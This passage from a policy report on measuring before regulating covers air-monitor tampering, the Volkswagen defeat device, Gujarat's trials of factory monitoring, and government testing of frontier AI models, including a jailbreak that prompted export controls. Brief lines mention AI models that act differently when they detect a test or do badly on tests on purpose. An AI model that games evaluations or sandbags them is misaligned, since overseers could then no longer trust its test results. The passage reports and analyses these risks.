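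Reported pollution rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, while satellites showed no change in the air. The average after the switch was 99.5, so the old figures had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. The increase was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities with separate estimates. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have hidden more.

Cities could switch before their deadlines, and about half of the first wave did. Officials with something to hide might have chosen a season when pollution was falling anyway, to make the jump look smaller. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also analysed the cities that switched exactly on the deadline, whose dates were less likely to be strategic.

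Better readings also changed what residents did. Barwick and colleagues used the same staged introduction of monitors, along with records of card payments, air-purifier sales and deaths. After monitoring began in a city, people made fewer shopping trips when pollution was high, and purifier purchases almost doubled within a year. A given rise in pollution also caused fewer deaths than before. Barwick and colleagues estimate the health benefits at 93 billion yuan a year or more, nearly ten times the costs. Officials were publicising the dangers of smog at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the readings from that of the publicity. It still suggests that measurement can reduce harm even without a limit on pollution, if people have some way to protect themselves.

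Monitoring also affected how officials enforced existing rules. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, compared Chinese factories near the new monitors with factories farther away. Officials took more action against the nearby factories, particularly the heavy polluters, and pollution fell. The effect came mainly from officials whose careers depended on their results.

Some local officials distorted the readings by spraying water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then became more likely to give other public contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

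After a city signed one of these contracts, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Officials also took less action against polluting factories within 15 kilometres of a station. The evidence for collusion is indirect, because cities did not award contracts at random and satellite measurements are less precise than those on the ground. It is stronger because the rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

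### Making firms report greenhouse gases

Since 2010, American industrial plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes the figures for each plant. The rule does not limit their emissions. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power plants that had to report with smaller plants that did not. The reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent relative to the others, and those owned by publicly listed companies cut theirs by more.

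Some of that reduction was probably not real. Companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions towards the ones that did not have to report. This inflates the estimate because it lowers emissions in the reporting group and raises them in the comparison group. Large and small plants may also have responded differently to the fall in natural gas prices during the same years.

From 2013, Britain required companies listed on the main stock markets to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many of their factories and power stations already reported to the EU's carbon market, so researchers had figures from before the change. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the affected companies with similar European firms, rather than large plants with small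 ones. It found that the companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to those firms, with no clear loss of profit margin. Regulators had had most of this information for years, which suggests that showing it to investors made the difference. However, Britain also began taxing the carbon in power stations' fuel in 2013, so the size of the effect is less certain.

The American programme is now in doubt. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the duty to report for almost every industry and suspending it until 2034 for most oil and gas operations. Its head, Lee Zeldin, called the programme red tape that did nothing to improve air quality. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reported in August that the oil and gas industry, which relies on the federal system, was trying to save it while weakening the methane requirements. Companies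 that claim tax credits for storing carbon dioxide underground, for example, have used their reports to the EPA to show how much they stored.

The EPA has meanwhile removed much of the basis for federal limits. In 2026 it rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, according to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, and states and environmental groups are challenging the decision in court. Plants still face no lasting limit on their emissions after fifteen years of figures for individual plants.

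### Whether rules follow

Most of these studies measure pollution, deaths or the conduct of firms and officials. They provide much less evidence on whether monitoring makes a government more likely to adopt a rule. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) likewise finds little evidence on how public information and systems of government combine to change environmental regulation, and notes that most studies cover only the United States or China.

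Researchers could use the embassy monitors to study adoption by recording when each of the 36 host countries adopted or tightened a standard and comparing them with countries that had no monitor. With so few countries, they would probably detect only a large effect, and they would still have to account for how the State Department chose the locations.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The American air-quality network provides a test of how people respond when they know the measuring schedule. The EPA judges whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal road funding. To save money, many stations sample only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. According to an official 1993 estimate, daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for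 sampling every sixth day.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, roughly the usual difference between a weekend and a weekday. The gap was more than 7 per cent after a month in which a county had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when the county's air had recently been clean.

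Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so few other explanations fit. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cheat. There was no gap around stations that sampled every day, and where the EPA retired a station, the gap closed. The most telling check used more than 800 stations that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule. No legal standard applied to their readings, and the air around them was no cleaner on monitored days.

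The gap could matter for a county near the limit, which was then 15 micrograms. If its monitor averages 14.5 and the air is 7 per cent worse on the other five days of every cycle, the true average is about 15.3, so the county passes when it should fail. This is an extreme case, since Zou found gaps that large only after bad months.

Zou could not identify who was cutting pollution on monitored days. Individual factories seldom know how close their county is to failing, but local officials do. On monitored days, officials in 346 areas were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days were also more common where the wood-products industry was a big employer. Its plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity, so they have room to shift work between days. The method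 is limited because the satellite passes over only once a day, at around 10:30 in the morning.

Some local agencies may have switched off their air quality monitors when they expected high pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors stopped recording on days when officials had forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on such days.

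### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen automated the same kind of response. American regulators approve new cars based on a laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers at a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked for the test using the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure. For example, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. The software ran the pollution controls fully only when the readings matched the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

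The laboratory test could not reveal how much a car emitted on the road, however accurate its instruments were. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board. The group expected cars built for America's strict limits to do well. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California laboratory.

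California's regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The road tests gave American officials proof that Volkswagen had broken the law, which already banned such software. Europe needed a new rule, and officials there had been developing a road test since 2011, when the European Commission's own scientists reported that diesel cars on the road emitted several times the laboratory limit. National governments agreed on limits for that test in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, and at first let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

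### When a measure becomes a target

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the government used them to control the economy. More generally, a measure becomes less reliable when people gain or lose depending on its result. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test present a similar problem.

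Goodhart's law complicates the case for measuring first. Firms and officials have less reason to distort readings before a rule exists, as data from the stations for unregulated pollutants suggest. A government that tests an instrument during that period may conclude that it works well, then find it much less reliable once fines depend on it.

Governments can make gaming harder without giving up measurement. Around stations that sampled every third day, Zou found no significant gap on average between pollution on sampling days and other days, though some places still showed signs of gaming. Randomizing the sampling dates would help only if local officials could not learn them in advance. The satellites and portable analysers were effective because the people being monitored did not control them. China sought the same independence by paying private firms to run its monitors, but cities could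 still influence those firms by offering them other work.

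## Randomised trials: monitoring factories in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who tested their smoke. This gave the auditors a more direct conflict of interest than China's monitoring firms had. Since about 2010, a group of economists has worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, on four experiments. Each experiment changed how the board measured pollution or used the measurements, for a set of factories chosen by lottery.

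Gujarat already had binding pollution rules when the experiments began. Indian regulations require factories to install pollution control equipment and to limit the concentration of particles in their chimney gas, usually to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Officials enforce the limit by visiting factories and sampling the gas. They can close a factory that exceeds the limit, but they reserve such penalties for severe cases, so routine violations carry little risk for a factory.

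### Auditors and inspectors

*Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) describes how the first experiment arose from a discrepancy between audits that showed widespread compliance and the black smoke rising from hundreds of small chimneys. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) traced the discrepancy to the auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was usually higher.

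For a randomly chosen group of factories, the board assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory's pollution as within the limit when it was over, and the factories cut their emissions. The limit and penalties had not changed, so in this case better measurement reduced pollution without a new rule. The factories probably responded because the board already received audit reports and sometimes punished the worst offenders.

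In the next experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had the board double its inspections of some factories, chosen at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the rules. But the extra inspections did not uncover more extreme polluters, meaning factories at five times the limit or above, and compliance improved only slightly.

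The extra visits seem to have been wasted on the wrong factories. When the board chose where to inspect, it visited half of all factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the direct comparison. They also infer from the model that the board knew little about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would therefore reduce emissions.

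### Continuous monitors in Surat

The third experiment tested something close to that prediction. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) covers 373 factories in and around Surat, nearly all in textiles. The board told them to install monitors that measure particles in the chimney and continuously send the readings to its server. Eleven factories tried the equipment first. A lottery then assigned 141 to install it early, 82 later and 139 last. The main comparison is between the early and last groups.

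Most of the monitors work by sensing the electric charge that particles induce as they pass a probe. Engineers have to convert this signal into an amount of dust, so they take about nine samples by hand while the boiler runs at different loads and fit a straight line:

particles = a + b × current

Falsified hand samples give the wrong values of a and b, which make every later reading wrong too. This happened in Surat, where in 2017 the board noticed that monitors whose calibration the factories had arranged showed less pollution than earlier inspections had found. Independent engineers recalibrated them and found much higher emissions.

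Many factories also bought the cheapest device available, suppliers had no trained staff in the city, and internet connections and electricity failed. Sudarshan says the technology was effectively unusable in Surat from 2014 to 2016, although large plants in rich countries had used it for years.

By the end of the trial the equipment was working much better. In June 2019, 97 per cent of the early group was sending data to the board, compared with none of the last group. Across 967 hand samples, a rise of one standard deviation in a monitor's reading was associated with a rise of 0.88 standard deviations in the sample. This is a close match, but the samples came from the calibration process, so they show that a well-calibrated monitor tracks pollution and are weaker evidence of how accurate the monitors remained months later.

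From March 2018 the board also had a schedule for acting on the readings. Each week it identified the five factories with the worst pollution. A factory would get a text message after one week on the list, a letter after two, a meeting after three, and a visit from an inspector after four. If the inspector's own sample exceeded the limit, the board would begin legal action.

#### No measurable difference

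The monitors had no detectable effect on pollution. At the final survey the average concentration was 185 milligrams per cubic metre. The early group's average was about 20 lower than the last group's, but the standard error was 29, so the true difference could plausibly be from 76 lower to 37 higher. Surveyors also graded the darkness of the factories' smoke from outside and found no difference.

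Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have been too small. They had planned it to detect a fall in concentrations of about 20 per cent, assuming a standard deviation between factories of 85, but the actual standard deviation was 211. An analysis using logarithms, which gives less weight to a few very dirty factories, is more informative. Its results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 14 per cent, though a smaller one remains possible.

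Average pollution fell from 338 to 185 during the trial, but it fell in both groups. Someone who looked only at the factories with monitors would have concluded that the monitors cut pollution nearly in half.

Greenstone and colleagues offer two further explanations for the result. One is that the groups differed less than planned, because 40 per cent of the last group had also installed monitors by the end, though none was sending data. EPIC India, the research team's institute, adds that these factories may have cleaned up early because they expected the board to see their emissions soon. If so, the trial underestimates the effect of monitoring. Nobody can check this, because the trial had no group of factories that expected never to have monitors.

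The other explanation is that the board could not punish a factory based on a monitor reading, because only samples taken in person were legally valid. Sudarshan found support for this in the board's records, where a very high result from an in-person sample made legal action more likely but a very high monitor reading did not. But the records also show that, although the board sent the texts and letters and held the meetings, it was no more likely to take a sample from a factory in the early group or to start legal action against it.

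The law is only part of the explanation. The board could legally send an inspector wherever the readings were high, and its own schedule required it to, but it rarely did. Chinese officials did act against factories near new automatic monitors, mainly where their promotion depended on the results.

### A market that used the readings

In 2019 the board put some of Surat's factories under a new rule that relied on the monitors. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) report on 318 factories that burned coal or similar fuels and had to have monitors. A lottery placed 162 of them in a permit market, similar in design to the American sulphur market, and left 156 under the old system. Since both groups had monitors, a difference between them should reflect the new rule.

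Each permit allowed a factory to emit one kilogram of particles during a period of four to six weeks. The board capped the total, gave out 80 per cent of the permits free in proportion to the size of each factory's boilers and heaters, and auctioned the rest. Factories could then trade permits. They had to pay a deposit, from which the board would take a fine of 200 rupees for every kilogram not covered by a permit. Permits usually sold for between 5 and 16 rupees, so buying one was far cheaper than paying the fine. As in the American market, a deliberately high estimate replaced any missing readings.

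The board enforced these rules from the first period, when one factory emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. At 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 missing permits, it owed 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. It had also not paid its deposit, so the board closed it and let it reopen two weeks later, after it had paid.

Factories held enough permits 99 per cent of the time over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic. The figure is 97 per cent without the extra permits that the board gave to factories still closed after the lockdown. Before the market, only 66 per cent of the same factories had met the old concentration limit. The market and the old limit are different rules, and a dirty factory can comply with the market by buying permits, so the change in emissions is the more important result.

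Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others, or about 18 to 27 per cent when the logarithmic estimates are converted exactly. The range reflects missing data. The researchers had to leave out twenty factories outside the market and six inside it that never sent a single day of readings. The remaining factories outside the market also reported less often than those inside, especially at the start. The estimated effect was larger when the researchers filled in the missing months, apparently because the factories that failed to report tended to be dirtier.

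#### How much of the effect was a stricter limit?

The board set the first cap at 280 tons a month, largely by guesswork. It assumed that every factory ran at full capacity and emitted as much as the old limit allowed. Once trading began, the readings showed the cap was too high, and low permit prices suggested that cutting pollution was cheap. The board lowered the cap to 200 tons, then 180, then 170. The measured effect therefore reflects both better enforcement and a tighter limit.

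The tightening of the cap does not seem to explain all of the difference in emissions. Factories in the market were already emitting about 300 kilograms a month less than the others at the start of the first period, when the cap was still 280 tons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because reporting was also least complete then.

The market also limited the total weight of pollution instead of its concentration, allowed trading, and replaced occasional harsh penalties with automatic fines in proportion to the violation. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance mainly to the fines. A fixed limit for each factory, enforced with the same monitors and fines, might have cut pollution by a similar amount, but nobody tested one. Trading lowered the cost. The researchers used the prices factories bid for permits to estimate that the market reached a given level of emissions for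 11 per cent less than the old system would have.

Most factories could reduce pollution without buying anything. Nearly all already had some control equipment, because the board checked that it was installed, but they had little reason to run and maintain it properly. This makes Surat an unusually favourable place for a rule based on readings, since companies elsewhere might first have to buy equipment.

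Monitoring was the main expense, at about 5,000 dollars a year for each factory. If the market covered all 906 factories in Surat that burn solid fuel and cut their emissions by 30 per cent, monitoring would cost about 4.5 million dollars a year, and the factories would save 0.6 million on pollution control compared with the old system. Greenstone and colleagues put the value of longer lives at no less than 25 times the net cost, and at over 200 times using the most favourable estimate of how particles affect health.

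An older market in Santiago, Chile, gives some idea of what happens without good monitors. The authorities could not measure particles continuously, so they issued permits for boiler capacity as a proxy. Factories therefore received no credit for installing filters or switching to cleaner fuels. The market achieved little and broke up after many factories changed to natural gas because of its price. Surat's monitors had no measurable effect by themselves, but without them the board would probably have had to base its market on a similar proxy.

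### From proposal to market

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The economists propose pollution markets to state regulators, and the environment ministry asks them for a detailed paper |
| 2013 | India's central pollution board publishes its first technical standards for particle monitors, and Gujarat orders factories in Surat to install them |
| 2014 | Eleven factories test the monitors, and the central board requires monitors at large plants in 17 industries |
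| 2017 | The Gujarat board discovers the false calibrations |
| 2018 | The board begins sending warnings based on the readings |
| 2019 | The state government issues the market's rules in June, and real trading starts in September |

The market started nine years after it was proposed and six years after the technical standards. Whether this counts as a success for measuring first depends on what it is compared with. Some delay was unavoidable, because the market needed monitors. But the old limit was poorly enforced throughout, and the board could have used the readings to target inspections at least a year before the market started.

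The people who planned the monitors intended from the start to use them for an emissions market. They wrote the 2013 standards so that monitors could measure the total weight of particles, which a market needs and the old limit did not. Sudarshan thinks the prospect of a market also made the monitors easier to introduce, because it helped persuade Surat's industry association to accept them. Without a market, they would have meant more expense and scrutiny for nothing in return.

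Rules also improved the data. In the market trial, factories facing a charge for missing data reported more than those outside the market. At 66 factories with long records, monitors also sent readings more reliably after the board introduced its schedule of warnings in 2018, and more reliably again after the market began, but this comparison is weak evidence because engineers were also gaining experience over those years. Sudarshan concludes that a government may have to commit to using a new kind of measurement before it has solved all the technical problems. It must also check the readings independently, because penalties give factories a reason to falsify them.

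None of the four trials tested whether a government should measure or regulate first. That would require giving some cities a rule first and others monitors first, and nobody has done so. The Surat trials first changed which factories reported to the board, then changed the rule for factories that were all supposed to be reporting. Together they support the narrower conclusion that readings made no detectable difference when they carried no penalty, but a rule that attached automatic fines to the same kind of readings reduced pollution substantially. In the auditor trial, however, better information helped even under the old rule, presumably because the board was already used to acting on it.

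The trials dealt with a pollutant that was already known to be harmful and already limited by law, so they cannot show what measurement contributes when a government does not yet know whether a technology is dangerous. Surat was also the easiest place to start. The economists spent years trying to set up similar trials in Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu but could not find a suitable group of factories in either state. They also helped to design the Surat market and sat on the committee that supervised it, and another city could not count on that help.

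### After the trial

The board brought the remaining Surat factories into the market in September 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad, Gujarat's largest city, a year later. J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth* reports 294 factories in the Surat market, 120 in the Ahmedabad market, and plans for up to 600 more across the state by 2025.

The expansion has had problems. In April 2025 the head of Surat's textile processors' association told Mongabay India that the market was on hold until the state government clarified whether sales tax applied to permits. He also said his members were happy with the market and were using fuel more efficiently. In the same article Annanya Mahajan, a researcher at a Delhi think tank, argued that it was too early to ask other states' pollution boards to run auctions and collect fines when many of their technical posts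 were vacant.

Large plants across India have been required to install monitors since 2014, but they are still in much the same position as Surat's factories were before the market. Greenstone and colleagues note that regulators rarely use the readings for enforcement and cannot base penalties on them.

Maharashtra's pollution board planned to launch India's first statewide market for sulphur dioxide emissions on 17 November 2026 (Bhujbal, 2026, *Maharashtra To Launch India's First Statewide SO₂ Emissions Trading Scheme*). Eco-Business' *After Gujarat win, an emissions trading experiment heads to Rio* reports plans to try Gujarat's model in Rio de Janeiro too.

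## Government testing of AI models, 2023 to 2026

When Britain and the United States announced bodies to test frontier AI models in November 2023, neither had a law limiting what such a model could do. This reversed the order in Gujarat, where the pollution board had a legal limit to enforce long before it had reliable monitors. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The two governments' efforts since then are a continuing trial of the measurement-first strategy.

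### Britain and the international network

The British body grew out of a taskforce that the government had given 100 million pounds. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It concentrated on dangers such as cyber attacks, crime and weapons, and left bias and free speech to others. In 2025 its annual budget was about 66 million pounds.

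The institute cannot require developers to share a model or stop them from releasing one. Developers let it test unreleased models voluntarily, and in spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the large companies had not yet done so. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release and published the results.

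In December 2025 the British institute reported that models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried, though this was getting harder. They needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

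No British limit on AI models is publicly known to have resulted from this work. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. Ministers reportedly delayed partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration, a reason unrelated to the quality of the tests. The effect on companies is clearer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both described in 2025 fixing weaknesses that government testers had found.

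In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul supporting AI safety institutes and links between them. Their network first met in San Francisco that November. In an early joint exercise, several members ran the same tests on the same Meta model and got different scores because they had set the tests up slightly differently. At the end of 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to found its own AI Security Institute, which LawAI (2026) describes as carrying out the Seoul commitment.

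The network partly resembles the Group of Scientific Experts, which began designing a monitoring system for nuclear tests long before talks on the 1996 treaty opened. But the group's seismologists worked for a disarmament conference that could open treaty talks, and the AI network has no such parent body.

### The American duty to report

President Biden's order of October 2023 went further than Britain by requiring developers to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose requirements on industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to disclose the training and share the results of their safety tests. The tests included checks on whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Republicans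 and industry saw the reporting requirement as an overreach, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The order was in force too briefly to show whether the reports would have led to limits.

The US government kept its AI testing body after the repeal but gave up its legal right to information, so it depended on companies to grant access. The body had opened inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the body CAISI and told it to work on voluntary standards,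 national security risks and the assessment of foreign AI.

CAISI still produced useful results. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That September CAISI published a comparison of American models with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

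On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can use these versions to find out what someone could do with a model after getting past its refusals. If they ask a normal model to attack a network, they may learn only that it declines, not whether it is able to.

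By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published reports on only a few models. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The centre was also short of money. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for it for 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Axios puts its operating budget at $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI plan. Either figure is a small fraction of the British institute's funding.

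### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. He signed a version on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the order nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. One substantial change was that the final order asked developers to submit models 30 days ahead, down from 90 in the unsigned draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

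The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The tests had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered. The agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, about the tests, but the order does not mention CAISI.

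Officials set the threshold in advance, but a test result that crosses it triggers only a request for more access. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit, and nobody has to decide on a limit, however badly a model scores. The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or any other danger. The Congressional Research Service says the government may also miss models if big developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered group narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

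### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A stronger version, Claude Mythos 5, went only to selected users. Safeguards in Fable passed sensitive requests, such as those about hacking or biological weapons, to older and weaker models. By that Friday, Fable and Mythos were both offline.

In between, outside testers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* credits the discovery to Amazon and five other companies, and says the jailbreak unlocked the hacking abilities of the more advanced model. CyberScoop mentions Amazon and one other security researcher. Officials reasoned that if researchers in America could do it, foreign adversaries could too. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency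 Pod*, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June restricting foreign access, apparently after a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

The controls applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter, reported by *Fable's Return and Fallout*, that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

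Officials thus began to settle how to judge jailbreaks two weeks after acting on one. When they made the decision, government and industry had not agreed on how serious a safeguard failure had to be to cause alarm. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a standard scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Anthropic (2026) also called for a shared way of rating severity, but it had an interest in doing so because it had just lost its main product for eighteen days.

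Ordinary software flaws already have such a scale. Security teams score each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how difficult the attack is and how much damage it can do. A scale for jailbreaks would need to reflect how much skill the jailbreak takes and how widely it works. It would also need to compare what the unlocked model can do with what attackers can get elsewhere. The dispute over Fable was about that last comparison. Security experts told CyberScoop that the model was not a unique threat. If they were right, blocking foreigners from using that one model achieved little.

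### Did testing capacity help?

The government restricted a leading model three days after its release, whereas the EPA typically took years to decide on drinking water contaminants. CAISI's tests do not seem to explain this speed. Public accounts attribute the decision to Amazon's finding. The Commerce Department could act on that finding at once because it already controlled exports. The EPA was in a similar position when it suspended the weedkiller DCPA in 2024, although in that case it had demanded the study itself.

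There is more evidence that weak capacity led to an improvised decision. CAISI belongs to the same department as the export control bureau and had tested dozens of models, so it was well placed to compare Fable's flaw with those of its rivals, but no public account describes it doing so. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measurement body could fail if it was not connected to the officials who make decisions, and this may be an example. It is also possible that CAISI privately gave advice that officials followed or ignored.

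Better measurement would not have solved everything, because export law was poorly suited to the problem. It covers only foreign access, but an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Even with a perfect severity score, the Commerce Department would have had no ordinary power to order Anthropic to fix the flaw within a week and keep the model running in the meantime.

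Keeping the 2023 reporting duty might not have helped either, because it covered tests that developers ran or commissioned, and in this case other companies found the problem. But a longer period of reporting could have given officials and developers a common vocabulary and some practice. Asad Ramzanali, a former technology official under Biden, told Axios that Trump's team was now right to set rules but "we should never have been here". Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed the government's failure to recruit and keep technical experts.

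Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was happier with the new arrangements. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely that summer after its own talks with the government, and he called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. After what had happened to Fable, though, few developers would want to risk the consequences of refusing a voluntary review. The export controls probably did more than the text of the June order to get developers to cooperate with it.

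### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline that Trump's order had set in June, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the announcement came weeks after runaway AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Those break-ins may have affected what the framework contains, but the June deadline better explains its timing.

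CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for it under freedom of information law. The government sent 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the White House's cyber office had refused at the end of October to hand over the key documents, despite its September agreement with the group. No later release is known.

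Some secrecy makes sense because published hacking tests could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to score well on them or to do badly on purpose. There is a parallel in air monitoring, where American counties with a published sampling schedule had cleaner air on the sampling days. But the tests can stay secret without keeping the whole framework secret. Outsiders cannot tell which companies have agreed to what, or what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

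The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already have security clearances and take no money from AI developers. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", since companies with that status get early access to the most capable models and the order does not say how the government will pick them.

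A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in and assign an auditor to each model. The memo states that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they select. This overlooks the work of CAISI and the British institute but is fair for much of what developers publish. Gujarat's regulator used a similar system to make factory auditors report more honestly, but it also had engineers repeat some of the measurements, and repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for a secret model.

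In July, NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

#### An accord and a new name

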